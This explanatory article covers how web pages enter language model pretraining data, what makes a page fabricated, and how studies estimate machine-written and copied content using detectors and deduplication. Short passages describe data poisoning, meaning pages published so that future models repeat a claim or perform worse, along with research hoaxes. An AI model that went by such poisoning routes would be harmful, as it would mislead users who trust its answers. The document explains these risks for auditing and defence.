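# Fabricated web pages and fake personas in language model training data

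## How web pages become training data, and what counts as fabricated

A large language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next token, usually a word or part of a word. It learns to do this mostly from web pages. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model is trained on trillions of tokens. In openly published training recipes, most of these tokens come from Common Crawl, a public archive that releases a snapshot of the web roughly every month. Some of the archived pages are fabricated, meaning they misrepresent where their text came from, who wrote it or whether its claims are true.

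People who assemble or audit a training corpus will want to know how much fabricated text it holds and whether that matters. Published figures often don't answer these questions, even when they appear to, because they are counts of chatbot-written pages instead of deceptive ones, or of web pages instead of training tokens.

### From page to model

*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, documents the whole route with counts. Suppose a plumber puts up a page on how to thaw a frozen pipe. It passes through these stages:

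1. Crawling: a program fetches the page and stores its code, as Common Crawl did for the 104 snapshots that Olmo 3's developers used.
2. Text extraction: software discards the menus and layout code and keeps the running text about the pipe.
3. Language identification: a small classifier guesses the language, and the page stays because it is in English.
4. Rule-based filters: simple tests drop pages from blocklisted addresses, pages of extreme length, and pages full of symbols, repetition or stock spam phrases.
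5. Deduplication: the developers remove exact and near copies, so that one version of the text remains if ten directories have reprinted it.
6. Quality scoring: a quality classifier, a small model that has seen examples of wanted and unwanted text, gives the page a score.
7. Mixing: the developers decide how much of each source and topic the model will see, and how often the best-scoring pages repeat.
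8. Pretraining: the model predicts the page token by token, along with some 5.9 trillion tokens of other text.
9. Post-training: later stages, such as instruction tuning, turn this base model into an assistant with much smaller sets of example conversations and graded answers.

The order of these steps varies, and Olmo 3's developers ran most of their rules before the language test. They began with 252.6 billion captured documents. The rules and the language test left 38.8 billion, and deduplication left 9.7 billion. The final mix contains 3.15 billion web documents, so at most about one captured document in eighty reached the model. Less text was lost than this ratio suggests, because exact copies alone made up 67% of what went into deduplication. Among near copies, the developers kept the one with the latest crawl date, which can mean keeping a scraped page (one that takes its text from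 another site without presenting it as a copy) and removing the plumber's original.

A page can therefore be on the web without entering the training data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, treat the chance that a text is included as a product of probabilities, including the chance that a crawler captures it and the chance that the captured text survives filtering. If either is zero, the page has no effect on the model through training, however bad it is.

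### Learning a claim without its source

Suppose a page in the final mix contains the sentence "The mill closed after a fire." When the model has read as far as "after a", it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training then adjusts the model so that "fire" becomes a little more probable in that position. For a document of tokens x₁ to x_T, training reduces the quantity

−Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

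summed over all positions t. Only tokens appear in this expression. It has no term for the author and none for the truth, so if a flood closed the mill, the adjustment towards "fire" is exactly the same. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) makes the point in plain words: statements in pretraining carry no true/false labels, and the model gets only positive examples of fluent language. Other pages about the mill may pull the other way, of course, and what a model ends up asserting depends on all of them.

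A byline, if extraction keeps it, is only a few more tokens, and an invented doctor's name looks much like a real one. The web address would be more informative, but standard recipes leave it out. *MAPLE* (2026), a study of pretraining on news text with its origin attached, notes that an address encodes the outlet's country and identity, and that both are lost when developers reduce a corpus to plain text.

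In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) restored part of the web address by placing each document's domain name before its text for the first 90% of training. They used plain text for the last 10%. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way on 160 billion tokens matched the average test score of an ordinary one trained on 240 billion. Models can therefore use source information, but this doesn't show that they learn which sources to trust. Scrambled addresses also worked, which led Gao and colleagues to conclude that the address mainly groups documents by source. Putting a made-up address, factquizmaster.com, before quiz questions also improved the model's answers, although the site had no reputation.

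### Six properties, and how they come apart

People use "fake", "AI-generated" and "spam" almost interchangeably for web pages. Six separate properties hide behind these words:

- Copied: the text already stood on another site, word for word or nearly so.
- Spun: software automatically reworded an existing text so that it looks original.
- Machine-written: a language model generated the text or substantially edited it.
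- Signed by a fake persona: the page presents an invented author, expert, customer or commenter as a real person.
- False: the claims do not match the facts.
- Meant to poison: someone published the text in order to change how a future model behaves.

Any of them can occur alone, as these invented pages show.

| Invented page | Copied | Spun | Machine-written | Fake persona | False | Meant to poison | Fabricated? |
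|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A directory reprints a library's opening hours as its own text | yes | – | – | – | – | – | yes |
| A synonym-swapping program rewords a soup recipe, which still works | – | yes | – | – | – | – | yes |
| A plumber has a chatbot draft an unsigned page on frozen pipes, then checks it | – | – | yes | – | – | – | no |
| A copywriter gives sound pension advice in the name of an invented adviser | – | – | – | yes | – | – | yes |
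| A local historian, under their own name, makes up a flood of 1683 | – | – | – | – | yes | – | yes |
| An employee signs accurate product pages, hoping that future models will recommend the firm | – | – | – | – | – | yes | no |
| A chatbot writes a false story for a made-up county newspaper, with an invented reporter's byline | – | – | yes | yes | yes | – | yes |

Many people would reasonably call the employee's pages marketing. Whether they are data poisoning depends on their purpose, which is rarely clear from the page itself. Each of the other columns also needs its own kind of evidence. An auditor has to find the matching text to establish copying, look for the person to expose a fake persona, and check the facts to establish falsity. A detector, a program that estimates whether a text was machine-written, provides evidence for only one of the six columns.

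Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* that nearly a quarter of crawlable pages contained AI-generated text in August 2026. They count text that a model revised as well as text that it wrote from scratch. They find such text most often on the least-linked sites, such as those of a dog-walking service in Louisville and a German hair salon. A salon owner who has a chatbot edit the price list isn't deceiving anyone, so the estimate does not measure the share of pages that are fabricated.

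Developers also add machine-written text on purpose. After its main training run, Olmo 3 went through a shorter "midtraining" stage on 100 billion selected tokens. More than half of these came from sources that the developers label synthetic, such as mathematics problems and question-answer pairs. The report lists all of these sources, and nobody is misled about their origin.

NewsGuard (2026), a company that rates news sites and sells the ratings, uses a narrower category, the "AI content farm". A site qualifies if AI produces a substantial portion of its content, the site does not clearly disclose this, and an average reader would assume that people wrote it. This is much closer to fabrication, but the criteria still don't require any of the content to be false.

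A page can also have several writers. For example, a real reporter's article may be followed by comments from invented customers. Graf and colleagues point out that current pipelines mostly judge the document as a whole. A single label, "human" or "fabricated", will be wrong about part of such a page.

### Three percentages

The same text can make up very different shares of web pages, of documents in a finished corpus and of training tokens. Visokay and colleagues measured the share of web pages, out of all pages in a Common Crawl snapshot with at least 500 characters of main text. Filtering then changes the share of documents. The share of tokens also depends on document length and repetition, since Olmo 3's developers trained the model on their best-scoring web pages up to seven times.

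Suppose a crawl contains 1,000 pages, of which 250 are machine-written. Filters and deduplication keep 50 of these and 300 of the 750 human-written pages. The machine-written documents average 600 tokens and the human-written ones 1,000. The developers then pick the 40 documents with the highest quality scores, 2 machine-written and 38 human-written, and include each seven times.

| What one counts | Machine-written | Human | Machine-written share |
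|---|---|---|---|
| Pages in the crawl | 250 | 750 | 25% |
| Documents in the corpus | 50 | 300 | 14.3% |
| Tokens, each document once | 30,000 | 300,000 | 9.1% |
| Tokens in training, with repeats | 37,200 | 528,000 | 6.6% |

All four percentages are correct. "A quarter of the training data is machine-written" would be a mistake by a factor of almost four.

The error can also go the other way. If the top 40 documents had been 20 machine-written and 20 human, the last row would show 102,000 machine-written tokens and 420,000 human ones. The machine-written share of tokens would then be 19.5%, which is more than the share of documents. This is plausible because the quality classifier for Olmo 3 had chatbot conversations among its examples of good text, and such a classifier could well give smooth chatbot prose a high score.

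Real corpora have gaps of the same size. Academic PDFs make up about 2% of the documents in Olmo 3's final mix and 13.6% of its tokens. Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks together make up 0.067% of the documents in the pool that the developers chose from, 0.11% of the documents in the final mix and 0.04% of its tokens. Graf and colleagues give the 0.067% as Wikipedia's share of a modern pretraining corpus, but it is a share of documents before mixing, and it overstates the share of training tokens by more than half.

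### Learning a page and looking it up

A page can also shape an answer through retrieval, which none of these percentages cover. Many chatbots fetch web pages when a user asks a question and give the model the text along with the question. This doesn't change the model's parameters.

The large developers use separate robots to collect training data and to retrieve pages for search or user requests. OpenAI uses GPTBot to collect pages that may go into training, OAI-SearchBot for its search features, and ChatGPT-User to visit a page in response to a user's question. Anthropic has the same division between ClaudeBot, Claude-SearchBot and Claude-User. A site owner can admit one robot and refuse another. However, if a site admits both GPTBot and OAI-SearchBot, OpenAI may use a single crawl for both training and search, so the owner can't tell from the server log how the text was used.

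The two routes, search and training, work at different speeds. OpenAI says its search results can take about 24 hours to reflect a change in robots.txt, the file in which a site owner tells crawlers what they may fetch. Blocking ClaudeBot, by contrast, signals only that the site's future material should stay out of training. Whatever a model has already learned stays in its parameters until someone trains it further or replaces it. New pages also take time to reach a model through training. Olmo 3's web data ends in December 2024, and the report on the model appeared a year later.

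The delay helps in judging cases like the one in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026). Days before the US midterm elections, Huo reported that sites of unknown origin were posing as local news in key House races and that ChatGPT was using them in its answers. Material about a current campaign is more likely to reach those answers through retrieval than through training, though the answers alone can't prove it.

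Retrieval can show the model where a text comes from, which pretraining normally doesn't, but it is doubtful how much this helps. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open-weight models conflicting statements from invented sources. The models preferred governments and newspapers to private individuals and social media, but repeating the less credible source's statement could reverse the preference. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that how far models shifted their answers had almost no correlation with a source's reliability (0.03) and slightly more with its popularity (0.07). In a variant where the models first rated each source themselves, the shifts correlated more with their own ratings (0.46) than with the outside measure of reliability (0.089), so the models did act on their estimates of the sources, but the estimates were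 poor.

### Who makes fabricated pages

Most people who make fabricated pages probably want human readers, or at least page views, and aren't thinking about language models. If their pages end up in a training corpus, that is a side effect.

Advertising pays for much of this fabricated content. According to NewsGuard, a content farm called News 24 claimed in October 2025 that Coca-Cola had threatened to drop its Super Bowl sponsorship over the choice of half-time performer. Coca-Cola does not sponsor the Super Bowl, yet the story carried advertisements from Expedia, AT&T and other large brands. NewsGuard has a commercial interest in the problem because it sells its list of such sites to advertisers, but the advertisements earn money whether or not the story is true.

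Harrison Dupré and Christian (2026), in *How Three Brothers Built an AI Slop Empire*, describe a company, Brown Brothers Media, that buys established online publications and fills them with thousands of AI-generated articles a month to draw traffic from Google and other platforms. They also found fake writers and plagiarism, so this one business had at least three of the six properties. When they began asking questions, the company started deleting articles in bulk. Deleting an article doesn't remove copies that a crawler has already stored, so a corpus that draws on older snapshots may still contain it.

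Propagandists run content farms to persuade readers rather than to earn clicks. NewsGuard links 358 content farms to Storm-1516, a pro-Russian influence operation whose sites imitate local newspapers in the United States and Europe. The two motives can reinforce each other. A content farm called CitizenWatchReport published a false claim that two US senators had spent $814,000 on hotels in Ukraine. Russian state media amplified the claim, and large American social media accounts then spread it further.

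A few people do fabricate pages with language models in mind. Graf and colleagues distinguish attackers who want a future model to repeat a claim to its users from attackers who want to make the model worse. Research hoaxes can fall under the same definition of poisoning, though their motive is benign. A scientist or journalist publishes an invented disease or expert to see which systems will repeat it, and later admits the hoax. The admission is usually on a different page from the hoax, so a corpus can easily include one without the other.

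## Measuring how much of the web is machine-written

Of the six properties, machine-writing is the easiest to measure at scale, because a detector can score millions of pages unattended. Four studies from 2026 report headline figures of 10%, 21%, 24% and 35%. The figures differ mostly because the studies count different things. However, two of them used the same detector on the same archive a month apart, and their figures for English pages still differ by a factor of three.

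### From flagged pages to an estimate

An estimate takes five steps:

1. Choose a population, such as all pages in one crawl, the pages that appeared this year, or the documents that remain in a corpus after filtering.
2. Draw a random sample in which every page has a known chance of selection.
3. Extract the main text and set a minimum length, because detectors are unreliable on short passages.
4. Run the detector and record the share of pages that it flags.
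5. Correct this share for the detector's errors.

Many published figures stop at step 4. The flagged share differs from the machine-written share because every detector misses some machine-written pages and flags some human ones. Two numbers describe these errors. Sensitivity is the share of machine-written texts that the detector catches, and specificity is the share of human texts that it correctly leaves alone. If p is the true machine-written share, the flagged share q is

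q = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for p gives the Rogan-Gladen correction:

p = (q + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a detector has a sensitivity of 0.75 and a specificity of 0.95, and flags 190 of 1,000 pages. Then p = (0.19 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.75 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.14 / 0.70 = 20%. The detector caught 150 of the 200 machine-written pages and wrongly flagged 40 of the 800 human ones. Here the two errors almost cancel, but at other true shares they don't:

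| True share | Correctly flagged, per 1,000 pages | Wrongly flagged | Flagged share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 15 | 49 | 6.4% |
| 20% | 150 | 40 | 19% |
| 40% | 300 | 30 | 33% |

The raw share of pages flagged as machine-written is three times too high when such text is rare and too low when it is common. A chart of that share over the years therefore starts too high and rises too slowly.

The correction also enlarges the sampling error. With 1,000 pages, a flagged share of 19% has a margin of about ±2.4 points. Dividing by 0.70 widens this to ±3.5 points for p. If the divisor were 0.37, about what Visokay and colleagues found for their main detector on non-English pages, the margin would be ±6.6 points. An error in the assumed sensitivity is worse, because a larger sample doesn't reduce it. Assuming that the detector in the example catches 90% of machine-written text would give an estimate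 of 16.5% instead of 20%.

The two error rates need to be estimated as carefully as the sample is drawn. Visokay and colleagues estimated specificity by running their detectors on 30 crawls from before 2022, when web pages contained very little machine-written text, and treating nearly all flags as mistakes. Their main detector was Open Pangram, a free model from the company Pangram Labs. They had set its threshold so that it flagged 1% of human-written benchmark texts, but it flagged 4.5% of the old English-only pages. The rate was 2.2% on .edu sites, 5.2% on .com sites, and 28.5% on pages that combined English with another language. These bilingual pages make up a quarter of the August 2026 crawl, so false flags on them alone could raise an uncorrected total by up to seven percentage points.

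To check whether these flags were mistakes, the team gave 20,100 of the old pages to Pangram's commercial detector. It flagged two, and neither was among the 1,593 that the open model had flagged.

Sensitivity is harder to measure, because it requires texts known to be machine-written. Open Pangram caught 72.5% of fully machine-written English texts in collections it had not trained on. Including test texts from the same collection as Open Pangram's training data would have raised the figure to 89.9% and led Visokay and colleagues to understate the machine-written share by about a fifth. Open Pangram caught only 36.3% of machine-written texts in other languages.

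An auditor can use the same method on a finished corpus by running pre-2022 crawls through the corpus's own extraction and filters, then counting the pages the detector flags. Specificity figures from the raw web or a vendor's benchmark don't apply to the finished corpus, because filtering changes the mix of pages.

Even when the total is right, many individual flags can be wrong. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) gives an example for websites. Suppose that 5% of sites are machine-written and that a detector catches all of them, with a false positive rate of 1%. Among 10,000 sites, it correctly flags 500 and wrongly flags 95 (1% of the other 9,500), so about one in six flagged sites is human-written. A researcher who wants only the total can subtract the expected 95, but that doesn't help someone who uses the detector as a filter, because nothing shows which 95 they are.

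### All pages, or only the new ones

Machine-written pages make up a smaller share of all web pages than of new ones, because old pages stay online. Visokay and colleagues measured the share among all pages by sampling 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots, dating from January 2019 to August 2026. They oversampled well-linked domains, which a simple random sample would mostly miss, then weighted the results to match the actual mix of pages. The machine-written share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025 and by 8.1 points a year after that, reaching about 24% in August 2026.

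The share of pages containing machine-written text varied widely by language and domain. It was 32.8% for English-only pages and 17.0% for pages with no English. It was 29.5% on .com sites and about 6% on .edu and .gov sites. The team also sorted domains into six tiers by PageRank, which scores a domain by how many other domains link to it and how well linked those domains are. The share was 11.6% in the most central tier, which includes WordPress.org, the Internet Archive and the European Union, and 27.5% in the least central tier. The two least central tiers held 70.5% of the pages in August 2026 and accounted for 79% of the increase since December 2021.

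Among pages of at least 300 words, 30.2% contained machine-written text, about twice the share among pages of under 150 words. Long pages supply most of the tokens in a corpus, so the share of tokens on pages with machine-written text is probably above 24% before any filtering. Some of those tokens are human-written, because Visokay and colleagues include pages that a model only revised. The comparison by length is less certain than their other comparisons, because it assumes that the detectors catch machine-written text equally well at every length.

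*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a Pew Research Center study by Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), sampled 10,000 random English pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots between January 2021 and July 2026. It found significant signs of AI authorship on 10% of the pages from July 2026. Older pages could hardly be machine-written, so the study also looked separately at pages published after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and 35% of those showed such signs. However, only 10% to 15% of pages in a crawl carry a publication date in their code, and there is no reason to expect the undated ones to be similar.

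Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, measured only new material. They drew monthly samples of addresses that the Internet Archive first captured between August 2022 and May 2025, with at most one address per site. They took the longest paragraph from each page, discarded any that were under 100 words or not in English, and ran the rest through a commercial Pangram detector. By mid-2025, the detector classified about 35% of newly published websites as AI-generated or AI-assisted.

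The two 35% figures match partly by coincidence, though Bestvater and colleagues present them as broadly in line. Dolezal and colleagues' figure is for the newest sites in mid-2025, while the Pew figure averages all pages dated between late 2022 and July 2026, including pages from 2023, when machine-written text was much rarer. The share among dated pages from 2026 alone is presumably well above 35%. The one-address rule also gives a hair salon's site as much weight as a newspaper's, which raises the share if small sites contain more machine-written text, as Visokay and colleagues found.

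He and Govindan measured how many websites consist mostly of machine-written prose. They estimated the share at 20.9% for English-language sites that first appeared in Common Crawl's archive between January and July 2026, dating each site by the earliest capture among its sampled pages. The share was 7.3% across all 117,069 sites in their sample, which goes back to 2020.

He and Govindan's method needs 15 pages of English prose from each site, so it leaves out many of the small sites in Visokay and colleagues' two least central tiers, where the typical domain had between 9 and 28 pages in a crawl. Of the machine-written sites they found, 79.6% had a clear financial incentive, compared with 59.9% of other sites. The largest group with a shared advertising account has 18 sites, each crediting all its articles to a single fictitious author.

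| Study | What it counts | Text scored | Detector | Correction for errors | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages in a crawl with at least 500 characters of main text | Main text | Open Pangram, plus Binoculars for pages with English | Yes | 24% in August 2026 |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages in a crawl | Full body text | Open Pangram | No | 10% in July 2026 |
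| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages with a date after ChatGPT's release | Full body text | Open Pangram | No | 35% in July 2026 |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English sites, one page each | Longest paragraph | Pangram v3 | No | About 35% in mid-2025 |
| He and Govindan | New English sites with at least 15 pages of prose | Main text of 15 pages | Binoculars | No | 20.9% in January to July 2026 |

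### Why one detector gave 10% and 33%

Bestvater and colleagues ran Open Pangram on Common Crawl pages and estimated that 10% of English pages were machine-written in July 2026. Visokay and colleagues used the same detector on Common Crawl pages and estimated 32.8% for English-only pages in August. The extra month explains only about one percentage point of the difference, since the English-only share had been growing by 10.8 points a year. The sampling designs shouldn't matter much either, because a simple random sample and a correctly weighted stratified sample estimate the same share of pages.

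The estimated share of machine-written pages depends heavily on which pages are eligible. Only 58% of all captures in the archive meet Visokay and colleagues' minimum of 500 characters. Pew Research Center describes no minimum length. If it set none, login forms and near-empty product pages would count towards its total, although they give a detector almost no text to assess. If 58% of English captures are eligible and the rest contain no machine-written text, 32.8% of eligible pages equals 19% of all English pages.

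The two teams also gave the detector different text. Visokay and colleagues first isolated the main text of each page. Bestvater and colleagues used Common Crawl's ready-made text files, which leave out the HTML but can still contain menus and footers. The detector might miss a few machine-written paragraphs mixed in with this extra text.

In their own rough comparison, Visokay and colleagues estimate that the same detector would flag 13% to 19% if the total included all English captures and the main text were not extracted. They write that this range "brackets" Pew's 10%, but 10% lies below it. These differences therefore account for 14 to 20 of the 23 points, leaving 3 to 9.

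Part of the remainder probably comes from the threshold. Open Pangram gives each text a score from 0 to 1. Bestvater and colleagues counted every page that scored 0.2 or more, because this brought their results close to those of Pangram's commercial model. Visokay and colleagues set their threshold using benchmark texts. On pages from before ChatGPT, Bestvater and colleagues' procedure flagged about 1%, and Visokay and colleagues' procedure flagged 4.5% of English-only pages. Both used the same model, so Bestvater and colleagues' combination of threshold and input text must be more cautious. It therefore also misses more machine-written text, though neither study measured how much more.

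Error correction explains only part of the gap between the 10% and 32.8% estimates. Bestvater and colleagues didn't correct Pew's 10% figure. With an assumed false positive rate of 1% and a sensitivity of 0.72 from Visokay and colleagues' benchmarks, it becomes (0.10 − 0.01) / (0.72 − 0.01), or 12.7%. Conversely, a true share of 32.8% would produce a flagged share of about 27% at the error rates that Visokay and colleagues measured, which is still far above Pew's 10%.

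The definition of an English page could also affect the comparison. Visokay and colleagues put the machine-written share of bilingual pages at 20.2%. If Pew's sample includes such pages, the figure to compare with its 10% is about 28%, the average for all pages with some English.

This still leaves a few points without a firm explanation. Running both procedures on the same few thousand pages would show where they come from. Both studies, however, found that .com pages are about twice as likely as .org pages to contain machine-written text (29.5% and 14.6% in one, 9.4% and 4.6% in the other), and that .edu and .gov pages are much less likely than either to contain it.

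The higher figure is probably the better starting point for someone building a corpus. It covers pages with a reasonable amount of main text, which are closer to what a model will be trained on because filters usually discard nearly empty pages. A figure that includes every page may be better for estimating how often a crawler encounters machine-written text.

Detectors that agree on totals can also disagree about individual pages. Bestvater and colleagues also ran 62,370 of their pages through the commercial Pangram 3.3, and the two models agreed on 96%. Most pages were flagged by neither model, which makes high agreement easy to reach. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.61. If both models flagged about the same number of pages, these two figures imply that each flagged only about six in ten of the pages the other did.

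### Text that the detectors miss

Every correction depends on past error rates, but the models that write web pages keep changing. He and Govindan show how quickly a detector that worked well can fail as a result.

They used Binoculars, an open detector that measures how predictable a text is to a pair of language models. It needs no examples of machine-written text, which ought to help it with new models. To reduce its mistakes, they judged whole sites instead of pages:

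1. Take pages with at least 200 tokens of English text.
2. Drop pages that are not continuous prose, or that mostly repeat text from elsewhere on the site.
3. Score 15 of the remaining pages with Binoculars.
4. Give a small classifier the nine values that divide these scores into tenths, and let it label the site.

They tested the method on 10,000 sites from 2014 and on 1,172 sites whose page text they had replaced with text from eight language models. With one page per site, the method wrongly flagged 0.70% of the human sites and missed 15.2% of the machine-written ones. With 15 pages, these rates fell to 0.12% and 1.5%. In the example with 10,000 sites, about 11 of the flagged sites would be human-written instead of 95. One wrongly flagged site hosts the Bible, which appears so often in training data that language models can predict its text as easily as their own.

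In 2025 the method also worked on sites from commercial website builders, missing only 2.2% of those made with Wix. After Wix overhauled its builder in September 2026, He and Govindan generated 67 new sites with it, and their method detected none of them. They then built seven sites with each of nine models released in 2026. The method missed every site from five of the models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, and 86% of those from a sixth, Claude Sonnet 5.5. For the other three, MiniMax M2.5, GLM-5 and DeepSeek V3.2, it missed between none and 29%.

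The best of the other open detectors tested still missed 43% of the new Wix sites. In a small trial, Pangram's commercial detector correctly classified all 1,320 pages, half of them new Wix posts and half human-written pages from 2014. Checking 100,000 sites with Pangram would cost more than $100,000, compared with about $300 for Binoculars.

He and Govindan therefore treat their results as lower bounds. In their data, the machine-written share of new sites rose from 2.0% in late 2022 to 25.0% in the first half of 2025, then fell to 20.9% in early 2026. The last figure comes from 2,839 sites, with a sampling error of about ±1.5 points, so the fall is unlikely to be due to chance. He and Govindan suspect that people had switched to newer models, so detection may have got worse while machine-written text kept spreading.

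The same problem could affect Visokay and colleagues' estimate of 24%. They measured the detectors' sensitivity on texts from models of 2025 and earlier, many of them from 2023. They allowed the detectors' error rates to shift once, after 2021, and assumed that they stayed constant from then on. Their 95% interval of 22.9% to 24.4% depends on this assumption. When they assumed no shift at all, the estimate was 27.7%, although this fitted the data much worse. In a trial on part of the data, they let the detectors' specificity drift from crawl to crawl. The estimate then ranged from 9% to 22%, depending on how much drift they allowed. The data couldn't show which version was right, because the number of flagged pages can rise either when machine-written text spreads or when the detector makes more mistakes.

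Binoculars, the second detector that Visokay and colleagues used, flagged only 8% to 13% of the English and bilingual pages that Open Pangram flagged in the most recent crawls. One possible reason, suggested by He and Govindan's tests, is that much of the recent text comes from models that Binoculars can't recognise. Another is that Binoculars often misses text that people wrote together with a model. It caught 34% of such texts, while Open Pangram caught 94%. The 24% estimate depends almost entirely on Open Pangram. The non-English estimate of 17.0% depends on it completely, and ranged from 13.3% to 18.4% under other reasonable assumptions.

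Three of the four studies of the web thus depend on detectors from one company. Pangram Labs gave research credits to Visokay and colleagues and a grant to Dolezal and colleagues, and both teams state that the company had no influence on their work. Its detectors also make similar mistakes, which is a more serious concern. On one English benchmark, the commercial Pangram 4 missed 36% of the machine-written texts that the open model missed, but only 4% of those the open model caught. Agreement between two Pangram models is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated detectors. An auditor with a limited budget could score most of a sample with a free detector and send a random part of it to a commercial one from a different developer.

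### Machine-written and false

Two studies have looked for a link between machine-writing and factual errors, and they seem to contradict each other.

Dolezal and colleagues tested whether machine-written text makes the web less accurate by comparing monthly samples of web pages. They had a language model extract up to five checkable claims from each page, such as dates and statistics, and asked 50 people to look for evidence for or against them. If machine-written text does make the web less accurate, the share of claims refuted by the evidence should be higher in months with more of it. They found no significant relationship. The correlation was −0.19, with a p-value of 0.27, which means that a correlation at least this strong would appear about a quarter of the time if there were no link.

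In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) ran a Pangram detector on 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers published online in the summer of 2025. The detector labelled 9.1% of them as partly or fully AI-generated. The rate was 1.7% at papers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% at smaller ones. The researchers then checked 200 articles by hand and found at least one hallucinated claim, such as an invented quotation or a wrong date, in 41 of the 100 labelled "AI-generated" and 5 of the 100 labelled "human-written".

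The ratio is imprecise because the human group had only five faulty articles. A standard calculation gives a 95% interval from about 3 to 20. Machine-written articles clearly had faults more often, but the cause is less clear. They were more common in small papers and on topics such as weather, technology and health, and a paper that lets a chatbot write its articles may also have fewer editors to catch mistakes. The cause hardly matters for auditing a corpus, because a flag can be a useful warning even if machine-writing didn't cause the error, but it would matter to someone who wanted to know whether banning chatbots would make the articles accurate.

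The two studies also used different units. Russell and colleagues counted articles with at least one hallucinated claim, so their 41% is a share of articles, not of claims. An article with one invented quotation and thirty correct statements would be included. Dolezal and colleagues counted claims, but over whole months, in which most pages were human-written. They counted a claim as false only if the checkers could refute it, so an invented quotation from a local shopkeeper would often be marked "not enough evidence".

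Finally, Dolezal and colleagues checked very few pages. Each of the 50 people received five articles, so the study covered at most 250 articles over nearly three years, or seven to eight a month. If machine-written pages everywhere were as unreliable as the flagged newspaper articles, and all other pages were as reliable as the human-written ones, the share of new pages with an error would rise from 5% to about 18% as the machine-written share rose from zero to 35%. With seven articles a month, the number of faulty articles would rise from one every three months to slightly more than one a month. A study of this size could easily miss such a change, so its result is weak evidence that machine-written pages are as accurate as others.

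However, newspaper articles aren't typical web pages, so the 41% shouldn't be applied to the quarter of the web that contains machine-written text. That quarter also includes pages that a model only revised. A better test would randomly sample web pages, match flagged and unflagged pages by length and topic, and have people check the same number of claims in each group without knowing which pages were flagged.

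## Measuring copied, reworded and machine-translated pages

A detector scores one page at a time, so it can't show that the same text appears on forty other sites. To find copies, a program has to compare pages with one another. This works well for word-for-word copies and fairly well for lightly edited ones, but it mostly fails on reworded pages and almost always misses translated ones.

### Exact copies and near copies

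The simplest way to find copied pages is exact hashing. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short number, and identical texts always get the same number. A deduplication program computes this number for every document and keeps one document per number. However, changing a single comma produces a different number, so this method misses a copy with a new date at the top.

To find near copies, programs compare short overlapping word sequences, or shingles. The three-word shingles of "open the nearest tap" are "open the nearest" and "the nearest tap". If A and B are the sets of shingles in two documents, their Jaccard similarity is the number of shingles they share divided by the number of different shingles in the two together:

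J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

It runs from 0, when they share none, to 1, when they have exactly the same ones. Take a sentence from the plumber's page, a lightly edited copy and a spun version:

- Original: Open the nearest tap and warm the frozen pipe slowly with a hair dryer until water runs freely again
- Light edit: First open the nearest tap and warm the frozen pipe slowly with a hair dryer until water runs freely
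- Spun: Open the closest tap and heat the frozen tube slowly with a hair blower until water flows freely again

Each version has 19 words and therefore 17 three-word shingles.

| Pair | Shared shingles | Different shingles in total | Jaccard similarity | The same measure on single words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original and light edit | 16 | 18 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Original and spun | 2 | 32 | 0.06 | 0.57 |
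| Light edit and spun | 2 | 32 | 0.06 | 0.50 |

The spun version keeps 14 of the 19 words in place, but each of the five changed words breaks three shingles, so only two still match. Comparing single words would reveal the resemblance, but it would also match many unrelated pages, because English pages share words like "the" and "with".

A large corpus has far too many pairs of documents to compare directly. The 12.8 billion web documents that remained after exact hashing in Olmo 3's corpus form about 80 billion billion pairs. Most developers therefore use a shortcut called MinHash:

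1. A hash function gives every shingle a number that is effectively random.
2. For each document, the program keeps only the smallest of these numbers.
3. It repeats this with many other hash functions, which reduces each document to a short list of minimums.
4. It treats documents as possible copies if their lists agree in enough places.

This works because every shingle in the two documents is equally likely to have the smallest number overall. The two documents' minimums match exactly when both documents contain that shingle, so the probability of a match equals the Jaccard similarity.

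*The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes an open web corpus deduplicated using five-word shingles and 112 hash functions in 14 groups of eight. Two documents counted as duplicates if all eight minimums agreed in at least one group. For documents with similarity J, the probability of this is 1 − (1 − J⁸)¹⁴, which is 99.9% for whole pages with a similarity of 0.89, 77% at 0.75 and 5% at 0.5. At 0.06, the similarity of the spun sentence, it is about three in a billion.

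### What a removal rate includes

Deduplication removed three quarters of the web documents in *Olmo 3*'s corpus, most of them as exact copies. After exact hashing, the developers used MinHash to find candidate near-duplicates and compared them directly, which removed 23% of the remaining documents. They then removed repeated passages of at least 500 bytes, keeping at least one occurrence of each, which eliminated another 14% of the text.

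The removal rate depends strongly on which pages one compares, so a rate of three quarters doesn't mean that scrapers made three quarters of the pages. Penedo and colleagues had 36 trillion tokens from 96 Common Crawl snapshots. Deduplicating each snapshot separately left 20 trillion tokens, a removal rate of 44%, while deduplicating all the snapshots together left 4 trillion, a rate of 89%. Much of the difference presumably comes from pages that Common Crawl had captured repeatedly.

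*Dolma* (2024), which documents an earlier corpus for the Olmo models, separates repeat captures of the same web address from copies at different addresses. Repeat captures made up 53.2% of the documents. Of the rest, 14.9% (7% of the original total) had exactly the same text as a document at another address. Even this 7% includes empty pages, single pages with several addresses, and news agency stories that many newspapers print legitimately.

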